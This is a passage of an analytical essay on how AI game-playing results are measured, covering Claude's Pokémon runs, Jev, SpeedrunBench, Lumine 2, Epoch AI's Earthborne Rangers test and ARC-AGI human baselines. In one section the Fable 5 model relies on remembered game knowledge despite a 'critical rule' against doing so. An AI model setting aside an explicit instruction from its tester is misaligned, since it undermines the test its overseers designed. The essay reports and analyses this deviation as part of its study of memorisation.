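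A commenter under the post who had watched these runs disagreed. According to the commenter, Claude Opus 4.6 could see that one square looked different and sometimes suggested that it might be a switch. More often it decided that the circle was a decoration or an item, and it tended to ignore items. Claude rarely tried to find the right square before moving the boulder. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, and the note helped with the next puzzles until Claude deleted it while tidying its files.

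The commenter compared this with a child playing in the 1990s, who wouldn't know what a switch looked like either, but after many hours of play would know what an item looks like and could tell that the circle wasn't one. In the commenter's view, Claude could see the circle but lacked the visual memory to identify it, and it planned badly even when it guessed correctly. This seems more convincing than the explanation that Claude simply couldn't see the switch, because it couldn't have described the switch in its notes without seeing it.

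Opus 4.7 recognised the switches without using the new zoom tool, which Hershey had probably added for this purpose. It also kept good notes on the solutions, so it could repeat a puzzle quickly when it had to. It was still slow to plan. In one puzzle, its notes and saved screenshots both showed a switch to the left, but it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

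Opus 4.7 was also lucky not to have the move Dig. Earlier versions of Claude had often used Dig to escape from caves when they struggled, which reset the puzzles. Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig when none of its Pokémon could learn it, and later threw the item away to make room in its bag. The harness had changed too. Opus 4.7 could press a button several times in one step during menus and conversations, so battles with wild Pokémon used up less of its limited record of recent play. But Hershey had by then removed some older aids, including a critic and hints about the graphics. Nobody has run the older models in the newer harness, so nobody knows how much each change contributed.

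Another episode helps distinguish problems of vision from problems of attention. One gym stands behind a small tree that the player has to cut down. Claude Opus 4.5 spent four days and about 8,000 steps walking round the top of the building, and tried to cut through the roof. After more than 13,000 steps elsewhere, it returned and found the tree almost at once. Neither the picture nor the model had changed, so Claude had been able to see the tree all along but had been looking for an open path.

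Other failures involved memory. In a burnt-out mansion on Cinnabar Island, switches open some barriers and close others. Opus 4.5 couldn't keep track of which switch did what, wrote mistakes in its notes and then relied on them. It took 112,000 steps to get through the mansion. Karten and colleagues describe the same weakness in Claude models generally, which follow false information for a long time once it has entered the record. They found that Gemini models tended to switch back and forth between conflicting goals, while GPT models could stick to a poor plan for hours or days.

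These episodes partly support Bradshaw's diagnosis of poor memory and executive function, and also support the commenters who blamed Claude's vision. *Research Notes*, a 2025 experiment, ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in the same simple harness for Red and found that all three were very bad at interpreting the game visually. Its author considered adding a separate "Navigation Claude" to give directions, partly because getting through Mt. Moon without one might take 50,000 steps and cost about $1,500.

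### Winning without a language model

In September 2026, an AI system called Jev beat Pokémon Red. Jev is a decision model, which receives a list of options and gives the odds that each is the right one. It doesn't write or reason in text. Downing (2026) reported in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that it finished in under a week. It made 16,150 decisions at a total cost of $1.65, or about a hundredth of a cent each. A step in *Research Notes* had cost roughly 300 times as much.

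Software around Jev supplied the options, found the routes and followed a guide to the game. Christian Mathiesen, who built the project, acknowledges on its website, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, that Jev knew where to go next only "because it had a guide". The remark also promotes Mathiesen's company, which sells an assistant that guides people through software. When Jev reached a dead end, Claude Opus 5 coached it.

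Another version of Jev had to choose individual buttons, and it couldn't leave the first town. It used the same decision model as the version that finished the game, so the difference came entirely from the surrounding software and the coaching. We learn very little from the statement that an AI beat Pokémon, which is true of both Jev and Fable 5, unless we know what the AI had to decide.

The small team behind the specialised five-million-parameter network described earlier trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for useful actions. The network takes up about 20 megabytes and can remember at most about 1,000 steps, which *RL Algorithm and Policy* found to be enough.

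The team announced in March 2025 that its system could complete Red, two months before Gemini finished Blue. Its report, *Results and Concluding Thoughts*, says that the system wins "with a few caveats". The system relied on scripts, which are fixed instructions that take over in particular situations. The team had seen it win when they removed one script at a time, but didn't yet have a stable winning run without any of them. The team still hoped to have the network learn the boulder puzzles by itself.

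The rewards may also have contained some of the solution. A reader of the announcement, *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and &lt;10M Parameters* (2025), objected that the team had used its knowledge of the game to decide what to reward in difficult places such as the Safari Zone. If a program earns points for approaching the right object, it doesn't have to discover that the object matters. Language models get similar knowledge from walkthroughs in their training data, and Jev got it from a guide.

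### Why steps, hours and button presses give different rankings

A single step may contain one button press or twenty, so a harness that allows more presses per step will reduce the number of steps even if the model plays no better. Opus 4.7 needed fewer steps than Opus 4.6 to get equally far, but a commenter suspected that it had pressed more buttons. Counting button presses is also flawed, because careless presses that do no harm count as much as wasted hours of planning.

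Hours depend on how quickly the model produces its reasoning and on the company's computers. A model that thinks carefully before a good move may look worse than one that rushes. The two measures agree poorly across four completed runs with figures for both.

| Run | Steps | Hours | Steps per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, first run | 106,505 | 813 | 131 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, second run | 36,801 | 406.5 | 91 |
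| o3, Red | 18,184 | 388 | 47 |
| GPT-5.1, Crystal | 9,454 | 108 | 88 |

The o3 model took half as many steps as Gemini did in its second run, but measured in hours it was less than 5% faster, and only slightly faster than the crowd on Twitch. The projects counted actions in slightly different ways, and Karten and colleagues point out that "steps", "actions" and "turns" have no shared definition. The figures are good enough to show a large improvement within one project, but not to rank models from different projects.

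### A common course for every model

Karten and colleagues organised the PokéAgent Challenge to try to solve this problem. Every system plays Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series, from the start to the first badge, with 15 milestones along the way. Each receives the screen and a limited set of facts about its team, but no information about puzzles, items or moving obstacles. Each time a system sends button presses, that counts as one action. The game keeps running while a system reasons, so slow reasoning adds to its time, as it would for a person.

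A top human speedrunner (someone who tries to finish a game as fast as possible) completed the route in 18 minutes, and average human players took about 82. The choice of model made a large difference even when both models used the organisers' own harness. Gemini 3 Flash took 2 hours and 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's times ranged from under six and a half hours to almost 21.

The organisers also held a competition in 2025. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six reached the badge. The winning team, Heatz, had a language model divide the route into smaller goals and write a program for each, then trained a fast neural network to imitate and improve on those programs. Its system finished in 40 minutes and 13 seconds, about half the time the average human players took. The best system that used a language model throughout took a little over 89 minutes, with help from a pathfinder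 that read the walkable squares from the game's memory.

Here too, the ranking depended on the measure. Heatz took 1,608 steps. A team called Deepest took 649, fewer than any other finisher, but came fifth because its model spent longer reasoning and needed more than two hours.

Without a harness, even the best language models completed effectively none of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got caught in conversations. General harnesses made for programming, such as Claude Code, also did badly, because the models lost track of their progress. Results from Pokémon battles suggest that standard tests wouldn't have fully predicted these failures. Two underlying factors account for 91% of the variation in models' scores on standard tests, but only 27% of the variation in their battle results. That comparison covers just 16 models, and battles are a small part of the adventure,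 so it is weak evidence about which models would finish the game.

These findings describe models from 2025 and early 2026. In October 2026, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues published more recent findings in *SpeedrunBench*. They ran several models in OpenCode, a general programming harness, and had them play Blue from screenshots, with the first badge as the goal. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all earned it. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, stopped making progress soon after Professor Oak handed over the Pokédex, the player's electronic encyclopaedia. The PokéAgent Challenge used a different game, but the result suggests that the strongest models now need much less special help.

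Fujinuma and colleagues measured time in frames, the pictures that the Game Boy draws about 60 times a second. Each input advanced the game by one frame, so the time a model spent thinking did not count. Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of play. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 79 minutes and Grok 4.6 about 133. The human record is around 11 minutes. In another test, the models received a recording of Opus 5's run and had 200 attempts to improve it, but the resulting runs still took nearly four times as long as the record.

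In the PokéAgent Challenge, average human players took about four and a half times as long as the top speedrunner. If the ratio between average players and the record holder is similar in Pokémon Blue, Opus 5 reached the first badge at about the pace of an average player.

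## Do other games, above all unfamiliar ones, make a better test?

A model that reaches the first badge of Pokémon Blue at an average player's pace has been trained on far more text about Pokémon than the average player has read. In a game that nobody has written about, a model would have to work out for itself what to do.

### What Fable 5 knew before it looked

The best evidence of how much the guides matter comes from the blogger qingze, who gave Claude Fable 5 very little other help. In the vision-only FireRed run of July 2026, the model could only press buttons and rewrite its notes. It played a Chinese fan translation of the game, and its instructions included a "critical rule" against relying on remembered knowledge of Pokémon.

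Fable 5 relied on its prior knowledge of Pokémon anyway. At turn 78, just after picking its first Pokémon, it wrote that its rival would choose Charmander and start a battle. It planned to then go north to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel from the shop and bring it back. The game had shown it none of this, and the parcel didn't appear for another 141 turns. Much later, the model recognised an ordinary opponent on Route 3 by his opening line about shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon he had. The place names on the screen were in Chinese, but its notes and reasoning used the English ones, including "Viridian" 304 times.

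qingze doesn't think the model strictly broke the rule, because it treated its memories as guesses and checked them against the screen. No model could follow the rule completely either, since it takes prior knowledge even to recognise a dialogue box. A tester who wants to know what a model can do without a guide therefore has to change the game rather than the instructions.

qingze first tried Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese. Over 763 turns and three fresh starts, Fable 5 never got across the first route, although it correctly worked out that the player can jump down the ledges there but not climb back up. In FireRed it had visited two towns and delivered the parcel by turn 278. But Crystal is a famous game too. The model knew its early errands in outline, and qingze's explanation is that it remembered FireRed in much finer detail.

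A better comparison came from Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game released in January 2026 in which the player joins the villains. It is so recent and obscure that the model had probably not been trained on a guide to it. qingze used the same harness as before and stopped both runs after 2,000 turns.

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge, then part of Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
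| Time a person would need to get that far (estimate) | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Share of the main story (estimate) | 10% | 1% |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Conversations it repeated | 6 | 34 |
| Updates to its notes | 68 | 66 |

Comparing the share of each story that Fable 5 completed overstates the gap between the two games. FireRed takes about 25 hours to finish and the fan-made game at least 60, so the same amount of progress is a smaller share of the fan-made game. Measured by the time a person would need, Fable 5 got about three times as far in FireRed as in the fan-made game.

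The model played the new game with some care. After losing to a fellow recruit, it wrote down a plan, trained its Pokémon and won the rematch. It worked out that it could cross light blue water but not dark blue water. It also taught a Pokémon called Sentret to surf, which the official games don't allow.

But it kept getting lost. At turn 456 it stood in front of a building with a Poké Ball emblem, guessed that this was the Pokémon Center, and walked on. More than 1,100 turns later, a character gave it an errand there, and it went back to its starting base instead. When the run ended, it was still guessing in its notes how to reach the building.

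These are single runs, and another pair might have come out differently. The fan-made game also opens in a warehouse maze that is much harder to get through than FireRed's first town, so the map may explain part of the gap. qingze plans to settle this by rearranging FireRed's map so that the game looks the same but remembered directions lead the wrong way.

In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma and colleagues tried another way of isolating memorisation. They paired Pokémon with Tuxemon, a similar open-source game that far fewer people have written about. For each game, ten models had to edit a recording of button presses so that it reached the first gym faster. All ten produced at least one faster Pokémon run, but four never produced a Tuxemon run that reached the gym. However, the two best models cut the Tuxemon time by 6.9% and 5.9%, while no model cut the Pokémon time by more than 1%.

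The models' rankings in the two games had a correlation of −0.18, so doing well at one didn't predict doing well at the other. Memorisation could explain this, but so could chance, because there were only ten models and their Pokémon times were very close together.

Finishing a famous game shows that a system can carry out a long task whose outline it learned in training. That is an achievement, since earlier Claude models were trained on much the same guides and still spent weeks in Silph Co. But finishing such a game is much weaker evidence that the system could get through one that nobody has explained to it.

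### Proposals for testing with unknown games

The idea of testing machines on unfamiliar games is older than language models. In 2012, Sam Adams and colleagues proposed a test using a wide range of video games, including some that the machines' developers didn't know about beforehand. Human-level play at any one game would not be enough. Including unfamiliar games would have excluded most of the special-purpose systems that have beaten Pokémon, because developers can't write a script for a boulder puzzle they have never seen.

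The rule doesn't exclude memorisation, though. A game can be unknown to a model's developers and still be in its training data, because no developer has read all of that data. The problem hardly existed in 2012, when game-playing programs weren't trained on data from across the internet.

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues have suggested a stricter test. According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a system should learn a new game in roughly the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure to the game or massive simulation.

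The time limit exists because programs that learn by trial and error may need millions or billions of simulated games. Even after that training, a change of colours can make them fail. Programs that plan ahead, like those for chess, need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models do badly at unfamiliar games unless somebody builds special software around them. NYU Tandon describes the proposed test as far beyond current systems.

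People use relevant knowledge when they learn a new game, as the experiment by Dubey and colleagues showed, and a skilled player has also spent thousands of hours on other games. Learning a game "from scratch" therefore can't mean learning it without any relevant knowledge. A fair version of the test would forbid exposure to the game itself but allow experience of similar ones, for both machines and people.

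Togelius's standard is also high because it compares the machine with a skilled person. Plenty of adults would not play a modern action game well after 30 hours of practice, so a machine could fall short of the standard and still learn games as well as most people do.

### One tester and 49 Atari games

When researchers began testing programs on games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, they had to decide what "human level" meant. In 2015, DeepMind presented DQN, a program that learned to play 49 of these games from the picture and the score. DeepMind used the same design for every game but trained a separate copy for each, so no single copy could play them all.

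For comparison, DeepMind used one professional games tester, who had about two hours to practise each game. It then put every result on a scale where random play scored 0% and the tester scored 100%:

score = 100 × (program − random play) ÷ (tester − random play)

In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's score on the scale was therefore 100 × (401.2 − 1.7) ÷ (31.8 − 1.7), or 1,327%. DeepMind counted any score above 75% as comparable to a human, and DQN managed this in 29 of the 49 games.

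DQN scored no points at Montezuma's Revenge, a game that forecasters later included in a definition of AGI, while the human tester scored 4,367. The player has to climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and fetch a key before earning any points. People already know that a key is worth fetching, but a program that learns only from its score has nothing to learn from until it earns some points.

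Researchers then began rewarding programs for reaching screens they hadn't seen before. By 2018, one of OpenAI's programs had passed the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the enlarged standard set. It needed nearly 80 billion frames of experience, which is about 42 years of play at 60 frames a second. A time limit like Togelius's matters because a system that needs decades of practice to overtake somebody who practised for two hours doesn't learn as people do.

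The baseline was also doubtful. In 2019, Marin Toromanoff and two colleagues proposed comparing programs with human world records instead. The record for Breakout is 864 points, and the tester scored less than 4% of that. The best programs of the time fell far short of the records in most games. A program could therefore be superhuman compared with the tester but well below the human record, and neither comparison measured how an ordinary person would do.

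### From the screen to the end of the story

In 2026, AI systems finished several games that are much more complicated than any Atari game. GPT-6 Astra completed Portal, a 2007 puzzle game in which the player creates linked openings in walls and floors. The run cost $571, and the game paused while the model reasoned, so the model did not need quick reactions. In October, agents based on Google's Gemini 4 beat Minecraft. Both games have been popular for well over a decade and have many guides, so these results have the same weakness as the Pokémon ones.

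Progress was nevertheless fast. qingze cites VideoGameBench, a 2025 test in which models played well-known games from raw screenshots. The best models completed 0.48% of the games' content.

A different kind of system, Lumine 2, plays without pausing. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent that sees only the screen and uses only a keyboard and mouse. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a long role-playing game set in a future city, in 23.7 hours, and Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent receives five screenshots a second and acts just as often. It runs on a single consumer graphics card, which also runs the game.

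Faisal notes that the average player takes about 27.3 hours to finish Cyberpunk 2077. That figure comes from HowLongToBeat, so it has the same selection problem as the 26-hour figure for Pokémon, but Lumine 2 was clearly not much slower than people who finish the game.

Lumine 2 had help of another kind, because it learned from more than 10,000 hours of gameplay across 134 games. That averages about 75 hours per game, which is more than most people take to finish one. The games evidently included Cyberpunk 2077. Lumine 2 also finished the main story of that game's expansion, Phantom Liberty, which was not in its training data. This is a good test of whether the agent had merely memorised a route, but an expansion keeps the original game's controls, combat and most of its conventions, so it is only partly new.

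Entirely new games are better evidence. Faisal reports that 14 of the 35 games in the evaluation were absent from the training data, and that Lumine 2 made hours of progress in each. That doesn't mean it finished them, and there are no published success rates or counts of failed attempts for the individual games. The headline times don't show how many attempts the agent needed to get through a mission.

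Its predecessor had already shown some transfer between games. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent that learned from Genshin Impact, an open-world adventure. Without further training, it finished the opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail in five hours and a mission in Wuthering Waves in 100 minutes. The games are similar enough that someone who had played one would find many of the others' menus and conventions familiar, and the same company made Genshin Impact and Honkai: Star Rail.

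Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, measured the benefit of such experience more directly. They trained a system on many games, then trained it further on one it had never seen. It completed up to 52% more tasks than a system trained only on the new game, a gain that would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%. Experience of other games clearly helps, but the system still needs more training for each new game and doesn't learn it simply by playing.

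When an agent has trained on similar games, finishing a new one shows that it has learned skills common to the genre. Those skills are more general than knowledge of a route, and people also rely on experience with similar games. Experienced players of such games are therefore the right comparison, and beating a complete beginner would prove little.

The amount of guidance a game gives also matters. Cyberpunk 2077 marks the next objective and shows a route to it, whereas Pokémon Red may mention a destination once and never again. Such guidance may explain how Lumine 2 could finish a 24-hour story with a detailed memory of only the last 24 seconds and a rougher record of several minutes. Zou reports that controlling the character is no longer the main difficulty. The recurring failures involve memory and in-context learning, which means picking up something new during play without retraining.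 Togelius's test requires both abilities.

### Why speed separates systems that all finish

Three models earned the first badge in the online Pokémon runs by Fujinuma and colleagues, so a pass-or-fail score would rank them equally, even though the slowest, Grok 4.6, needed three times as much playing time as Opus 5. Comparing each model's time with the human record shows this difference, and a faster time is nearly always possible. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* similarly counts how many actions a model needs in games invented for the test.

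*SpeedrunBench* covers nine games, and the best model's average time in the main experiments was more than twice the human record. Models came closest in short platform games, where the player runs and jumps to the end of a level. They did much worse at longer games that need more planning.

One experiment showed that giving models a poor but working solution can keep them from finding a much better one. Fujinuma and colleagues gave six models a slow recording of a level in SuperTux, an open-source platform game, and 200 turns to improve it. None cut the time by more than 12%. When the models had to construct a run without the recording, five of the six produced one that was about four to five times faster. The sixth, GLM 5.2, never reached the end without it.

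The models moved beyond the slow recording when they could try up to 200 versions before each submission. With that help, DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7% of the SuperTux record. GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record for a level of Super Mario Land, but it took about 220,000 trial runs over 114 hours. That is impressive as a search for the fastest run, but it relies on the kind of massive simulation that Togelius wants to exclude.

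A world-record time would be as poor a pass mark for AGI as beating a chess grandmaster. Speed is a more useful measure when the system is compared with a group of ordinary players whose times have been measured.

### A board game that few people have written about

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has come closest to testing whether models learn an unfamiliar game about as quickly as people do. It chose Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness, because models are unlikely to have memorised it. The game is almost entirely cards and text, so poor vision wouldn't hold a model back much.

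The test covers the first five days of the game's story and has 21 objectives. A model normally plays ten times and can keep notes, and only the better of its last two scores counts. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, so ten would take 20 to 40 hours, roughly the time Togelius had in mind.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, published in July 2026, found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started higher.

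Much of the trouble came from fatigue. Each point removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and gets roughly 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than eight rounds, while random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. The models pursued objectives and ignored the creatures and obstacles that caused the fatigue. They also tried few different decks, even though the best deck might score twice as much as the worst.

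Epoch AI then gave the models all the advice that one experienced player could think of, but they completed only two to three and a half more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. So memorised advice can raise a score in this game as well, but only if the model can use it.

The expert score in the July study, 20 out of 21, came from a single experienced player. The institute guessed that beginners would complete between none and eight objectives in their first game. It then paid people to play, which nobody seems to have done for Pokémon. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, 15 people took part in July and August 2026, using a text interface much like the models'. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out early, and the best of the others completed all 21 objectives.

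The July finding was out of date by October, when Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. It did so by exploiting one very powerful card that let it avoid much of the travelling and fatigue. Earlier models had used the card, but not to its full effect, and the best human player had used it too. Epoch AI accepted the approach as legitimate but banned the card because it wanted to measure more than whether a model could find one trick.

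Epoch AI now reports that frontier models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best. The ban makes the comparison slightly unfair to the models, because the people played while the card was still allowed. The 13 people also came from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators, and some already knew the game. They were probably better at complicated board games than 13 random adults would be, which would make their median harder to beat.

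Models have also begun to learn from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing a model's score after its practice games with its score when it gets only two games and both count. At the time of the July study, practice either didn't help the models or made them worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. A guide in the training data can't explain this improvement, because the model would have had the same guide in both conditions. This improvement is better evidence of general ability than a finished game of Pokémon.

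The gains are still small enough for the harness to matter. When the harness summarised past play early rather than late, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Generality Labs, which audited the test for the institute, admired the choice of game but thought the set-up prevented models from showing all they could learn. Epoch AI largely agreed, but chose not to add more help because it wants to know how well models organise their own notes.

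Progress has been similarly quick on *Slay the Spire*, a video game in which the player fights with a deck of cards. *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's post, proposed a test much like Togelius's for the game's sequel. A model would have to win about as often as a top player after 50 hours of play. It could have a similar amount of practice, but no guides, no special training and no harness built for the game. The forecaster thought no system had yet done this. One project with a specialised harness had won six games out of ten at the easiest setting and none out of 21 two levels up.

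By October 2026, Epoch AI was reporting that leading models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Months earlier they could barely win at all. A high win rate alone doesn't meet the forecaster's conditions, because the first game is popular and models were probably trained on a lot of text about it.

Any game used as a test will become familiar, because people publish results and discuss strategies, and later models may train on what they write. Testers who want to keep the game new will have to replace it or change its map from time to time, and then measure people again. For Earthborne Rangers, wages for 15 people could have come to at most $27,000 before bonuses, which is little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

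## Are the ARC puzzles easy for people?

Testers can also invent new puzzles, for which no guides have been published. The AI researcher François Chollet did this in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released two more versions. The foundation says in its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that it designs the puzzles to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Nearly every puzzle has been solved by at least one person, but the average person fails a large share of them, and by late 2026 the best AI models did better than the average person.

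### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a game is a poor measure of intelligence because it depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. Developers with unlimited training data can train a system to whatever level of skill they like. Agent57 gained its skill at Atari games this way, through decades' worth of play.

Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition takes into account the range of tasks, how new they are to the system, what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 hours and the other after 5,000, the first has learned more efficiently, unless that person already knew a very similar game.

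*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer commentary, responds favourably to the definition of intelligence as learning efficiency but questions whether it fully captures the everyday idea. That objection seems fair, since we would still call a slow learner with a deep understanding of physics intelligent. But learning efficiency is clearly part of intelligence, and finishing a game of Pokémon doesn't show how efficiently the player learned.

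To compare learners fairly, a tester has to control for what they already know. Chollet built his puzzles on knowledge he thought was close to innate in people, such as the ideas that the world contains separate objects and that shapes have an inside and an outside.

### One puzzle, step by step

Each puzzle in the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 rows and columns and use ten colours.

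Here is an invented example. In the first pair, the starting grid is black except for a blue ring of eight cells around a single black cell. In the finished grid, the cell inside the ring is yellow. In the second pair, the starting grid has a larger blue ring around four black cells, and a blue C. In the finished grid, the four enclosed cells are yellow, but the C is unchanged. The solver then receives a grid with two rings and a horseshoe.

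A rule that fits both pairs is to turn any area that blue completely encloses yellow. The first pair alone might suggest that the middle of every blue shape turns yellow, but the C in the second pair has a gap in its edge, and its middle does not change. The solver should therefore fill the two rings and leave the horseshoe alone. The answer is correct only if every cell is right.

Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one should help only a little with the next. A program could learn from thousands of examples to fill rings, but the next puzzle might involve reflecting a shape or sorting objects by size.

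### Three meanings of "humans can solve it"

The claim that people can solve a set of puzzles may refer to the average person's score, the share of puzzles that at least two people solved, or the joint score of a panel, which gets credit for a puzzle if any member solves it. These measures can differ widely. Suppose ten people attempt the same ten puzzles, each person solves four, and each puzzle has four solvers. The average score is 40%, but the other two measures are both 100%.

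For ARC-AGI-1, the foundation relied on two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, according to its earlier technical report on the 2024 contest. Each solved the puzzles the other missed, so together they solved all of them. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but two people are far too few to represent the public.

*H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) gives a much better estimate of the average, from an independent study that tested 1,729 people across the 800 public puzzles, with three attempts at each. On average, people solved 76.2% of the 400 training puzzles (range 73.3% to 77.2%) and 64.2% of the 400 harder evaluation puzzles (range 55.9% to 68.9%). The study gives ranges because some participants dropped out.

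The average also depends on whom the researchers count. For *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk and Prolific, another website for paid studies, and gave most of them 17 simpler puzzles in the same style. They excluded some people based on their performance on very easy tasks. Excluding inattentive people makes sense for measuring what people can do, but it raises the human average, and researchers don't exclude a machine's bad runs in the same way.

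ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, such as applying several rules in order or working out what a symbol stands for. The foundation says people take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version.

The foundation also tested far more people this time. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports 515 sessions with 407 people between November 2024 and May 2025. Up to 34 people at a time worked at separate computers in a conference room for 90 minutes. Each received $115 to $150, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. They had varied occupations and differed widely in their experience of programming, mathematics and puzzles.

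Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. The 100% figure for ARC-AGI-2 therefore results from how the foundation chose the puzzles. It shows that every puzzle can be solved by somebody, which is useful to know when a machine fails one, but it doesn't mean that any single person would solve them all.

### Games without instructions

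ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 short games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the aim. In bp35, for instance, players have to discover that clicking on a green support removes it and that gravity can pull upwards.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They published only 25 games. The 110 private games are harder and mostly work differently, so practising on the public ones doesn't help much.

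The ARC Prize Foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco on weekdays. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 486 participants, but its website gives 458. The foundation paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a cut-off at 30. Ten people normally tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered it for inclusion only if at least two finished every level.

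A game can meet this rule even if most people would not finish it. If each person has a 20% chance of finishing, the chance that at least two out of ten finish is about 62% (1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹).

The published results show that this happens in practice. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists all 25 public games. Some examples follow, with the total for the full set.

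| Game | Attempts | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| ka59 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

Only six of the 25 public games had a completion rate above 50%. The rate for the private games is presumably lower, because the foundation deliberately made the public ones easier.

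Many of those who failed had still learned a lot. Only two people finished bp35, but another four completed eight of its nine levels. In ka59, however, three of the ten players didn't even complete the first level.

The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed gave up long before the prompt to stop. One reason to move on was that a new game offered another chance to earn $5. As with completion rates for video games, 42% is therefore a minimum for the share who could have finished if they had kept trying. But the foundation excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort and any attempt of 30 actions or fewer, which probably raised the figure.

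### How the score compares actions

The foundation scores ARC-AGI-3 games on the number of actions a player takes as well as on completion, so finishing a game isn't enough for a high score. This follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence, under which a system is more intelligent if it needs less experience of a game to master it.

For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the median as the baseline. Until April 2026 it used the second-best person, which made the score depend too much on one lucky run. The machine's score for a level is:

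level score = (human baseline ÷ machine's actions)²

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, because the ratio is squared. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from one to five and add up to 15. Suppose a machine plays such a game as follows.

| Level | Human baseline | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
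|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The machine's score for the game is 4.03 ÷ 15, or about 27%, although it completed four of the five levels. The overall score is the average across all games. Beating the baseline on one level adds a little extra credit, but that credit can only offset slower play on other levels.

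The baseline leaves out everyone who didn't complete the level, just as the 26 hours for Pokémon leaves out everyone who gave up. In the game sp80, only two of 12 people finished, so the baseline for the last level, which has the greatest weight, comes from those two. A score of 100% therefore means matching the typical successful player on every level of every game, which is much better than the average person does.

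OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of people's games that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. The average is below 100% because people lose credit for levels they don't complete and for taking more actions than the median, as about half of those who complete a level do.

The rule also doesn't count thinking time. A model may reason at length before each action, while the people had a time limit and earned their bonuses for finishing, not for saving actions. They may often have pressed a key just to see what it did. Using fewer actions than people is therefore less impressive than it sounds, though a model couldn't do it by blind trial and error.

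### Machine scores

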